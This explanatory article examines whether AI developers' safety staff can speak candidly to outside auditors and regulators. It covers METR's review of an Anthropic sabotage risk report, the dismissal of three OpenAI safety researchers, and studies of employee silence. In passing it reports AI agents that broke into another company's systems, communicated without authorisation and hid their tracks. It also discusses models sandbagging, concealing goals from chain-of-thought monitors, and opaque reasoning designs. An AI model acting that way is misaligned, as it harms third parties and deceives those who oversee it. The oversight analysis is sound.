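# Whether AI developers' safety staff can speak freely to auditors and regulators

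## Who questions safety staff and what they are asked

Companies that develop advanced AI models employ safety staff to test the models for dangerous abilities, monitor how they behave and build safeguards. The term also covers these employees' managers. Safety staff produce much of what outsiders learn about a model's risks, and outsiders increasingly want to question them directly. Some of these outsiders are external auditors, who examine a company's models or safety practices by agreement or because a law requires it, and who often call themselves evaluators or assessors. Others are regulators, the public authorities, including legislative committees, that can demand information from a developer. Whether safety staff can answer either group freely depends on contracts, the law and what their superiors say in passing.

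Whether safety staff can speak freely matters because some facts about a developer's safety exist only in their memory. A published safety report describes the tests a team ran and the conclusion it drew, but it rarely mentions a test the team cut short to meet a launch date or a warning that a manager overruled. Readers also cannot tell from the text how confident its writers were. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports that run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceding of these reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

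Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that developers have far more context on their own training runs than third parties could feasibly build up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders contribute independence, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators still receive limited and often unverifiable information and have days rather than weeks for their work; two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor in that position cannot reconstruct the missing knowledge from files and has to ask the people who have it. The auditor needs candid testimony from them, meaning a full and truthful answer, sworn or informal, that includes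 the facts and doubts their employer would rather not disclose.

### Four settings

A contracted auditor interviews staff on terms agreed with the company beforehand. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one such arrangement. METR is a nonprofit whose work includes studying the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could then privately contact those volunteers, and other employees, to arrange one-to-one interviews. Both organizations therefore influenced who was interviewed, and the one-to-one format kept managers from sitting in.

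Much of the time, the auditor sends questions and the company replies. METR (2026) records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for a later Anthropic report. An employee may draft a reply, but colleagues and managers can change it before it is sent. Auditors can also learn staff opinion secondhand. For a review in May 2026, METR received the list of questions from a survey Anthropic had run among its own staff, with details of the follow-up with participants. Private interviews have not become routine. In mid-October 2026, METR was still proposing that developers allow them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

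An embedded evaluator is an external auditor who works inside the company for a time, with some of an employee's access. Instead of holding scheduled interviews, the evaluator talks with staff day to day, at their desks or on the company's chat. The company selects the evaluator, but the evaluator can then largely decide whom to ask, and staff can approach the evaluator uninvited. The first placements were short. METR's *Updates* list a three-week placement in which one of its staff probed Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and a similar one at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

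In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR researchers office space, laptops and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with them, apart from a few closed categories, as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). No manager has to be present, but the conversations happen on Anthropic's premises and often on its equipment. Sharing is also less clearly voluntary here, because Anthropic encourages it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, and colleagues will notice someone who keeps declining to help a METR researcher working nearby. Casual conversations leave no agreed record, so an employee and Anthropic can later disagree about what the employee said.

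A regulator's inquiry is based on legal power rather than a contract. The regulator decides what to ask and often whom to question, but when it addresses a demand to the company, the company may get to choose which employee answers. An employee who gives evidence in person can normally bring a lawyer. If the employer pays for that lawyer or sends its own, the employer is in effect present. Refusing to answer can bring penalties, which vary by statute.

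Testimony to a legislature is usually public. The committee chooses its witnesses and generally starts by inviting them. Witnesses may decline, but committees of the US Congress can then issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. The employer testifies only if the committee asks it to, but its executives and anyone who might later hire the witness can watch the hearing. Legislators sometimes hear from an outside auditor instead of employees. On 30 September 2026, METR published written testimony by its president, Chris Painter, to the US Senate about an incident at OpenAI. An auditor's testimony about events inside a company depends heavily on what the auditor could learn from the company's records and employees, so a guarded answer in a private interview can leave a gap in the public testimony months later.

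### Answering, whistleblowing and the chilling effect

In all these settings the questioner normally starts the conversation, whereas a whistleblower decides that something is wrong, chooses whom to tell and when, and can take legal advice first. An employee who answers an auditor may have no complaint. Suppose the auditor asks whether the team had enough time to test a model, and the honest reply is "mostly". That reply can embarrass an employer as much as a deliberate disclosure would, but the employee has had only a few seconds to think about it. The difference also matters in law, because whether a statute protects a disclosure depends on who speaks, to whom and about what.

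A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear the consequences, whether or not anyone meant to silence them. An explicit ban is easier to deal with because someone has stated it, in writing or aloud. If a company forbids its staff to discuss a training method with auditors, an auditor can ask about the rule and note that it limited the review. Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee for disclosing something, from dismissal to a quiet loss of influence. It happens after someone has spoken, whereas a chilling effect keeps people from speaking at all, and a rumour of retaliation can cause one whether or not the rumour is true.

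It is also hard for outsiders to tell when staff are not speaking freely, because an employee who tells the auditor "yes, we had enough time" leaves the same record whether the answer is true or was given to avoid trouble.

The design of an inquiry can also discourage staff from speaking. In March 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejoined the company's board after an investigation found that his conduct did not mandate his removal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the investigation gave employees no way to share relevant information in confidence, though it is unknown what, if anything, they would have added.

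### What METR's questions changed

METR's review of the Anthropic risk report is a useful test of what questioning people adds to reading documents, because METR published a fairly detailed account of it. The report covered the risk of sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated this risk as very low, but not fully negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and similar models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025.

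Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft on 20 August 2025. METR replied with an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions on which its own analysis would rest, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one and why. Some were narrow and technical, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under test, and that the model had never appeared to underperform on purpose during training. The broadest was that Anthropic had held back nothing else that researchers would consider essential. Documents alone cannot settle that last assumption, because confirming it requires the judgement of people who know what the documents leave out.

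To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked the company to make the completed checklist available to employees. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to find out whether their own understanding matched. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, and it noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's beliefs and the checklist.

One set of assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for what appears there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning without behaving any better, which makes the text much less useful as a warning. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found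 evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised sections of the report. The first answer apparently reflected miscommunication inside the company about its training methods, which nobody had noticed until METR followed up.

METR's review drew on what Anthropic had disclosed. One of its three significant criticisms was that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals by never stating them, which METR thought more plausible because training had put some pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was very low. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had dealt with points METR raised along the way.

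Follow-up questions led to a change in a safety document that reading the draft alone had not produced. This evidence makes a weaker case for private interviews, because METR credits the change to its request for detail and the only interview just confirmed what the company had already said. One interviewee can't show much about what staff as a group would say, and an open call for volunteers may attract the people with the least to fear or the most to say.

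METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or on the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations. The absence of reports could equally mean that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to report it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that a later pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

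### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own over an extended period) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as the most serious of several intrusions that summer, during which the agents communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of the incident. The work was planned for two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited METR back twice because the first data had gaps. Outside investigators in such an inquiry depend on insiders throughout to explain which records exist and what they mean.

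The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI also responded to the breach. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, citing the breach as one reason. His essay set out three steps, and Anthropic took the first on its own, which was to admit independent evaluators into the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he promised these evaluators direct access to employees, among other things. Altman endorsed the idea on X, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he committed OpenAI to taking in evaluators with employee-like access too. By November, Amodei (2026) also wanted legislation to provide for embedded evaluators, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier,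 Part 2*.

Before the September pledges, auditors mostly dealt with a few designated contacts and written replies. The pledges gave them access to many more employees, most of whom had never had to be both careful and candid with an outsider in the building. The six METR researchers assigned to Anthropic were at work by mid-October. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors on 9 October, according to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. About a week earlier, it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it calls mishandling of sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was its main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. He says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that "talking to METR was my job".

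## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) covered the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with an external auditor, and he says it dismissed him for the way he did it. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns, but it has disclosed little about what it believes the three did wrong. Almost everything known about the reasons comes from one side or the other, and the most important conversations were private.

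### The researchers and the METR inquiry

Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can explain or predict what the model does. In 2025, before either joined OpenAI, they led a paper that urged developers to preserve monitorability. Its co-authors included Wang and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At OpenAI, Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter the three published after their dismissal, says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term.

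All three had voiced their concerns publicly. The AI commentator thezvi collected some of their posts, including one in which Korbak called himself "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. This history gives both sides a little support. OpenAI had tolerated blunt criticism, so criticism alone does not easily explain a sudden dismissal. But the company also removed three of its best-known internal critics in one afternoon, and their colleagues almost certainly noticed.

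After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's leaders agreed to let METR investigate. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that dealt with the auditors.

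METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help interpret the agents' logs. Greenblatt had publicly called for an investigation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), he and two METR researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's workplace Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to the open letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the inquiry while it was under way.

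METR published its report on 26 August. OpenAI soon cited the research by METR and Redwood, along with its own publications, in its defence when Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked about the breach, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office. The argument over auditors' access began before the dismissals. In a September letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal raised concerns about OpenAI's "reported steps to limit independent accountability", according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*.

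### From a news story to the inspection of phones

Balesni knew Greenblatt through a separate project. Over the summer, employees at several AI companies discussed new model designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid those designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

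By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the technique "opaque recurrence". Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried publicly about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The story concerned one of the company's most closely guarded secrets, and within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.

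Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of what happened next. OpenAI's security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees. They suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the designs of OpenAI's models and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the phones' owners had switched on disappearing messages, a setting that automatically deletes messages after a chosen time.

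Without the messages, OpenAI could not check everything its employees had told Greenblatt, and the researchers could not use them to clear themselves. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. That is a fair defence of the habit in general, but a weaker one for talks with an auditor about a confidential incident, because the company has an obvious interest in keeping a record of them. An employee may have equally good reasons to want a channel that managers don't read.

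About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

### What the managers reportedly said

In a post on X on 8 October, reproduced by The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety met him and told him "they no longer trust me", and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that he was told the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when, and that "nothing was put in writing".

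Balesni also posted his version on 8 October. KJZZ, which carried NPR's report, quotes him as writing that OpenAI no longer trusted him "because I was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email, and that people at the company were "now being told vague rumors internally to discredit us".

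Only the researchers have published accounts of these conversations, and OpenAI's statement of 9 October neither confirms nor disputes the wording. "Too much" may be a manager's exact phrase or Balesni's summary of a longer explanation. Wang's claim about rumours is less direct, because she had already left and was repeating what others told her. If the phrase is accurate, it is poor guidance for colleagues, because someone who hears that Balesni spoke "too much" to safety organisations learns that there is a limit but not where it is.

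In its first public explanation, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had parted ways with three people "for violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", as thezvi quotes it. The company did not name them at the time.

The researchers sent their open letter to three OpenAI bodies responsible for safety, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, and published it on 8 October. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones. They also asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with external safety organisations, and to share the letter widely inside the company.

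The day before the letter became public, an unnamed research leader at OpenAI responded to it in a memo to staff. The leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." KJZZ reports both remarks from a copy of the memo that OpenAI supplied. The company still stood by the dismissals. Wang replied on X, "Let's see how that pans out."

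### Where the two accounts conflict

The researchers deny being The Information's source and say they do not know who was. They say the article harmed their attempt to agree with other companies on limits to unmonitorable designs. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to the site. OpenAI's published statements accuse the three of mishandling sensitive information, a broader charge than leaking to a reporter. The investigators may have found other conduct they considered serious without ever identifying the leaker.

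Contact with outsiders is harder to assess because the two sides partly agree. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he says he made every effort to follow the policies in force at the time. Korbak and colleagues write that, as Balesni understood it, senior people supported his outreach. They add that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. OpenAI replies that its policies were "clear". It also told NPR that the three had broken them more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

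If the misconduct went beyond the work with the auditor, OpenAI presumably counted some of that work as misconduct. The company has denied firing anyone for "raising safety concerns or speaking out", but this leaves open whether it fired Korbak partly for how he dealt with METR. OpenAI and Korbak could be describing the same messages, which OpenAI may see as a breach of information rules and Korbak as a normal part of helping an investigation.

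Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had described the breach of trust as his contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. A company spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak had written on 8 October that the only reason he heard was his communication with METR. The two versions are compatible if OpenAI objected mainly to the channel, since Greenblatt was working for METR on the inquiry. An employer can reasonably insist on an approved channel, but it is unknown whether OpenAI had told Korbak before September to use one.

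Wang's case has no obvious link to Greenblatt. She says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting work, she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and the IT department failed to act. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by accident in September, she told the executive within minutes, and that she shared the contents with nobody. Hindustan Times paraphrased OpenAI's spokeswoman as saying that the company "didn't have a problem with the access itself". This concedes part of Wang's defence but leaves unclear what OpenAI did object to.

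On 9 October, OpenAI claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It added that it remains "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it did not see the researchers' actions that way. The Hans India reports that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not go into specifics.

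The researchers write that rumours inside OpenAI included an allegation about "a shared board-level memo". They say that nobody ever put this allegation to them and that they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption. It might concern the breach OpenAI has in mind, but no public evidence connects the two.

OpenAI says it has said little because it generally keeps employment matters private. thezvi, who is critical of the company, accepts that legal and ethical considerations can stop an employer from publishing good reasons for a dismissal. But privacy cannot explain why the three employees received nothing in writing, if their account is right. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns. Fear of a lawsuit might explain the silence, since a written reason can become evidence whether or not it is sound.

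The researchers believe that OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and Korbak thinks he was fired for his warnings about monitorability. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, finds the suspicion plausible because OpenAI gave each of the three a different and rather weak reason in meetings held at the same hour. The timing does suggest that OpenAI decided the cases together. The differing reasons are weaker evidence, because an investigation that starts with one leak and goes through several people's phones and accounts may well find a different problem with each person.

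It is also possible that the researchers committed no serious misconduct and OpenAI had no plan to silence critics. After the Wall Street Journal's investigation appeared, Balesni wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Investigators under pressure to find a leak could have read deleted messages as a sign of guilt. In that case OpenAI's managers would sincerely believe their account, and the researchers would be right that they had done nothing seriously wrong. The effect on colleagues might be much the same, because they see the dismissals but not what the managers believed.

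### Evidence of an effect on remaining staff

The researchers wrote in their letter that internal and external communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They blamed the abruptness of the dismissals and the lack of a clear rule. If conduct that seemed normal in September was grounds for dismissal by October, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid of raising safety concerns. The auditors had yet to arrive, and Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India.

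These reports are worth taking seriously, because former colleagues might well confide in Korbak sooner than in a journalist or the company. But they are second-hand, and they come from people in a dispute with OpenAI who have an interest in showing that it did harm. Korbak did not say how many colleagues he heard from, or whether any of them had declined to talk to an auditor. Wang's remark is a prediction. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before or after the dismissals.

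In October, thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Fear could explain their silence, but so could an instruction not to discuss a personnel case, or uncertainty about who was right. OpenAI said on 9 October that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI is an interested party, and its statement could be true even if some of those researchers have become more guarded.

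The research leader's memo may have reassured some staff, but thezvi doubts that it could do much, because OpenAI would have endorsed open dialogue whether or not it meant it. On this view, employees will believe the company only when they see that dealing openly with auditors doesn't damage anyone's career, which would take months or years. This is a strong argument about incentives, but it isn't evidence of how employees reacted.

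### Congress, California and the new rules

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. The members asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

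These are the right questions for judging between the accounts, but the letter's wording assumes part of the answer. It calls the three "apparent whistleblowers" and says that OpenAI fired them "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". The researchers describe that contact as part of their jobs, and OpenAI says that account is incomplete. The letter also had little force, because individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply. No reply from OpenAI had become public by late November.

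The three researchers do not appear to have sued the company or complained to a government agency either. But California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and he blames "an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

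Neither outlet mentions any claim about the dismissals. The case could still matter to the dispute because, if it goes ahead, the state's lawyers can seek internal documents and sworn testimony about how OpenAI handled the breach and its aftermath. Korbak would be an obvious witness. The state complains that OpenAI answered earlier subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

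On the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising them, among other things, "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work". Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". This is the largest placement that OpenAI has described in detail.

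Under those rules, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to an NPR story carried by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

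The arrangement leaves an employee on the list better off than Korbak was, because OpenAI has authorised the conversation beforehand. It does little for a colleague who is not on the list and has noticed something wrong, because the company will now find out if that colleague approaches an assessor. The arrangement also governs the assessors, whereas the open letter asked for clear rules for employees, which OpenAI does not appear to have published. The October dismissals are still the most vivid example available to a researcher trying to judge whether it is safe to message an outside expert.

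Balesni thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. He recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI had inspected the phones about a week before it dismissed him, so his account does not show whether the leak investigation had made the company warier of auditors.

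### Which records would settle it

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed three people who had pressed for more safety work, that two of them had helped with the Hugging Face investigation, or that Korbak used Signal alongside the company's own chat system. The claim that the three passed on confidential information remains an allegation, as does the claim that their advocacy was the real reason for their dismissal. OpenAI probably has written records of most of the disputed matters.

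| Question | Researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did confidential information reach Greenblatt? | They never shared any outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information | Slack logs, surviving Signal messages, the version of the proposal that Balesni sent |
| Did the rules forbid the contact? | It fell within their jobs, and policies were still taking shape | The policies were clear, and OpenAI had not approved Signal | Dated policies, Korbak's instructions for the inquiry, Balesni's authorisation |
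| What did Wang do wrong? | She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it | The access itself was not the problem | Mailbox logs, her requests to the IT department, her report to the executive |
| Was there a further breach? | Nobody put one to them | Yes, beyond what the letter covers | The investigation's findings and the evidence for them |
| Did advocacy play a part? | Yes, the stated reasons were pretexts | No | Messages among those who made the decision, and OpenAI's treatment of other staff who used Signal |

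The last row would be the hardest to resolve, since managers seldom record an improper motive. Comparing these dismissals with OpenAI's treatment of other employees would help more than any single document. If others used disappearing messages with outside contacts and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it dismissed these three. The charge of pretext would be much weaker if similar conduct had also led OpenAI to dismiss people with no record of safety advocacy.

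Instead of publishing any of this, OpenAI could let an independent reviewer read the file in confidence and report only whether the evidence supports the stated reasons. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could commission the review, though staff would have more reason to trust a reviewer the company's executives had not chosen.

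## How a manager's offhand remark changes what staff tell outsiders

OpenAI's remaining staff have to decide what to tell the next auditor without seeing the records that would explain the October dismissals. They go by what they can observe, including what managers say in passing. A remark can affect their answers even if the manager meant nothing by it.

### From the remark to the omission

In an invented example, a vice-president at an AI developer has just read a critical report by an external auditor. He opens a team meeting by saying, "I see some of you have made new friends." People laugh, and the meeting moves on. Anna, an engineer in the room, knows that her team cut a ten-day test of a new model to four days to meet the launch date.

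Anna now has to guess what the vice-president will reward or punish. He may have been joking, but he has a say in her promotion, he sounded annoyed about the report, and she can't remember him ever thanking anyone for being frank with an auditor. She decides that being frank with auditors is now a little riskier.

A week later the auditor asks Anna whether the team finished its tests. She could omit the shortened test and describe the ones that went well. She could say that everyone would like more time, but the team covered the main risks. Or she could suggest that the auditor ask her manager, who set the schedule. She wouldn't have to lie outright in any of these cases. The referral would sound helpful, although it would send the auditor to the person with the most reason to defend the schedule. The auditor would see a cooperative witness who responded to every question, and nothing in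 the interview notes would point to the four-day test.

The sequence can stop at any stage. Anna may miss the meeting, or trust her own manager enough to ignore what the vice-president said. The auditor may already have the test plan and ask about the missing six days, and a vague answer would then stand out. An alarming remark on its own is therefore weak evidence that anyone withheld anything.

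### When candour stops being worth the risk

A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how slight a remark can be and still change the answer. Let B be the benefit Anna expects from speaking candidly, such as a clear conscience or a safer model. Let p be the chance that speaking brings retaliation, and L her loss if it does. She speaks if

B > p × L.

Suppose B and L are percentages of a year's pay. B is 5, so Anna would give up about two and a half weeks' pay to have the truth known. L is 300, or three years' pay, much of it in unvested equity (company shares she receives only if she stays for a set time). Before the remark, she puts p at 1%, so the expected cost of speaking is 3. That is less than 5, so she speaks. If the remark raises her estimate to 5%, the expected cost rises to 15 and she keeps quiet, although she still thinks she would probably be fine.

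Her break-even point is B divided by L, or about 1.7%. If L were 100, because most of her shares had already vested, she would go on speaking until p reached 5%. The same remark can therefore silence one researcher but not a colleague with less to lose. Equity can be at stake in real cases too. Transformer reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity to be able to criticise the company.

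The calculation also suggests why an auditor would hear softened answers more often than refusals. If a softened answer is worth 3 to Anna and carries a 0.5% chance of retaliation, her expected loss is 1.5 and she comes out 1.5 ahead. Silence leaves her at zero, and full candour at p = 5% leaves her 10 behind.

Staying silent may also be risky, because a witness who misleads a regulator can face penalties. If Anna put the expected penalty at 12, she would do better to tell the whole truth and accept the net loss of 10. Misleading an auditor in a voluntary conversation rarely carries a comparable penalty, so a manager's remark will probably do more damage there than in sworn testimony.

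### What employees say they are afraid of

Few people reason this explicitly, and research on employee silence better shows what goes into the decision. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and advertising, recruited through part-time business classes at a large university. Of the 40, 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Of the 34, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it.

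The reasons they gave are more useful here than the totals. Most interviewees gave several.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Being labelled a troublemaker, complainer or the like | 30% |
| Damaging relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm to someone else | 20% |

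Retaliation in the usual sense came only fourth. If safety staff feel the same way, an executive's promise that nobody will lose their job for talking to auditors addresses a minority of their worries. In a part of the paper they call speculative, Milliken and colleagues suggest that once someone is labeled a "troublemaker", coworkers see everything the person does in that light and leave them out of important discussions. The person would then struggle to get the job done and lose still more credibility. A safety researcher who went through this would also stop hearing about the things an auditor most needs to ask about.

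When a manager says that the auditors never understand the technical material anyway, he makes an honest explanation seem less worthwhile to staff, even though he has threatened nobody.

Employees in the study often learned to be silent by watching others. One woman in financial services knew of a colleague who had complained and been told "you got what you deserved". She concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and only harm her standing. So a remark to one person can affect many who were not in the room. Milliken and colleagues add that frightened people more readily remember things that confirm their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. In Anna's case, a remark that should have moved p from 1% to 1.5% might move it to 5%.

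Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined beliefs that employees bring with them and seldom test. They began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere, and then developed questionnaires for five of them in two further studies. The questionnaires helped to predict silence at work beyond what other known factors explained. Agility Visual, a secondary source, reproduces a sample thought for each belief. In paraphrase, they are:

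- The person who helped create a process will take offence at suggestions for changing it.
- An employee shouldn't raise a problem without clear solutions.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors makes the boss look bad.
- An employee shouldn't embarrass a manager in front of the group without advance notice.
- Organisations reward people who go along quietly.

An interview with an auditor touches on nearly all of these beliefs. The auditor asks about processes that colleagues designed, and the answers may end up in a report that the manager's superiors read. The belief about solutions could be especially harmful, because a safety researcher's doubt about a model often begins as a hunch with no data behind it. An employee who holds these beliefs needs little prompting to stay quiet, and the vice-president's joke confirms what Anna already assumed.

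Such an employee may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people sometimes experience reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than distinct fear. If an auditor asked whether he felt free to talk, he could sincerely say yes and still leave out the shortened test because mentioning it would seem out of place.

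Both studies concern speaking to superiors, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to speaking to outsiders. Candour should be easier with an auditor, who has no power over anyone's promotion, has asked for the information and may be able to act on it. But telling an outsider can look more disloyal than telling the boss, and it can expose trade secrets. The figure of 85% who had stayed silent at least once comes from a small group of volunteers describing their whole time at an employer, so it is not a reliable estimate for AI developers. The reasons for silence probably apply to this setting better than the rates do.

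### Kinds of remark

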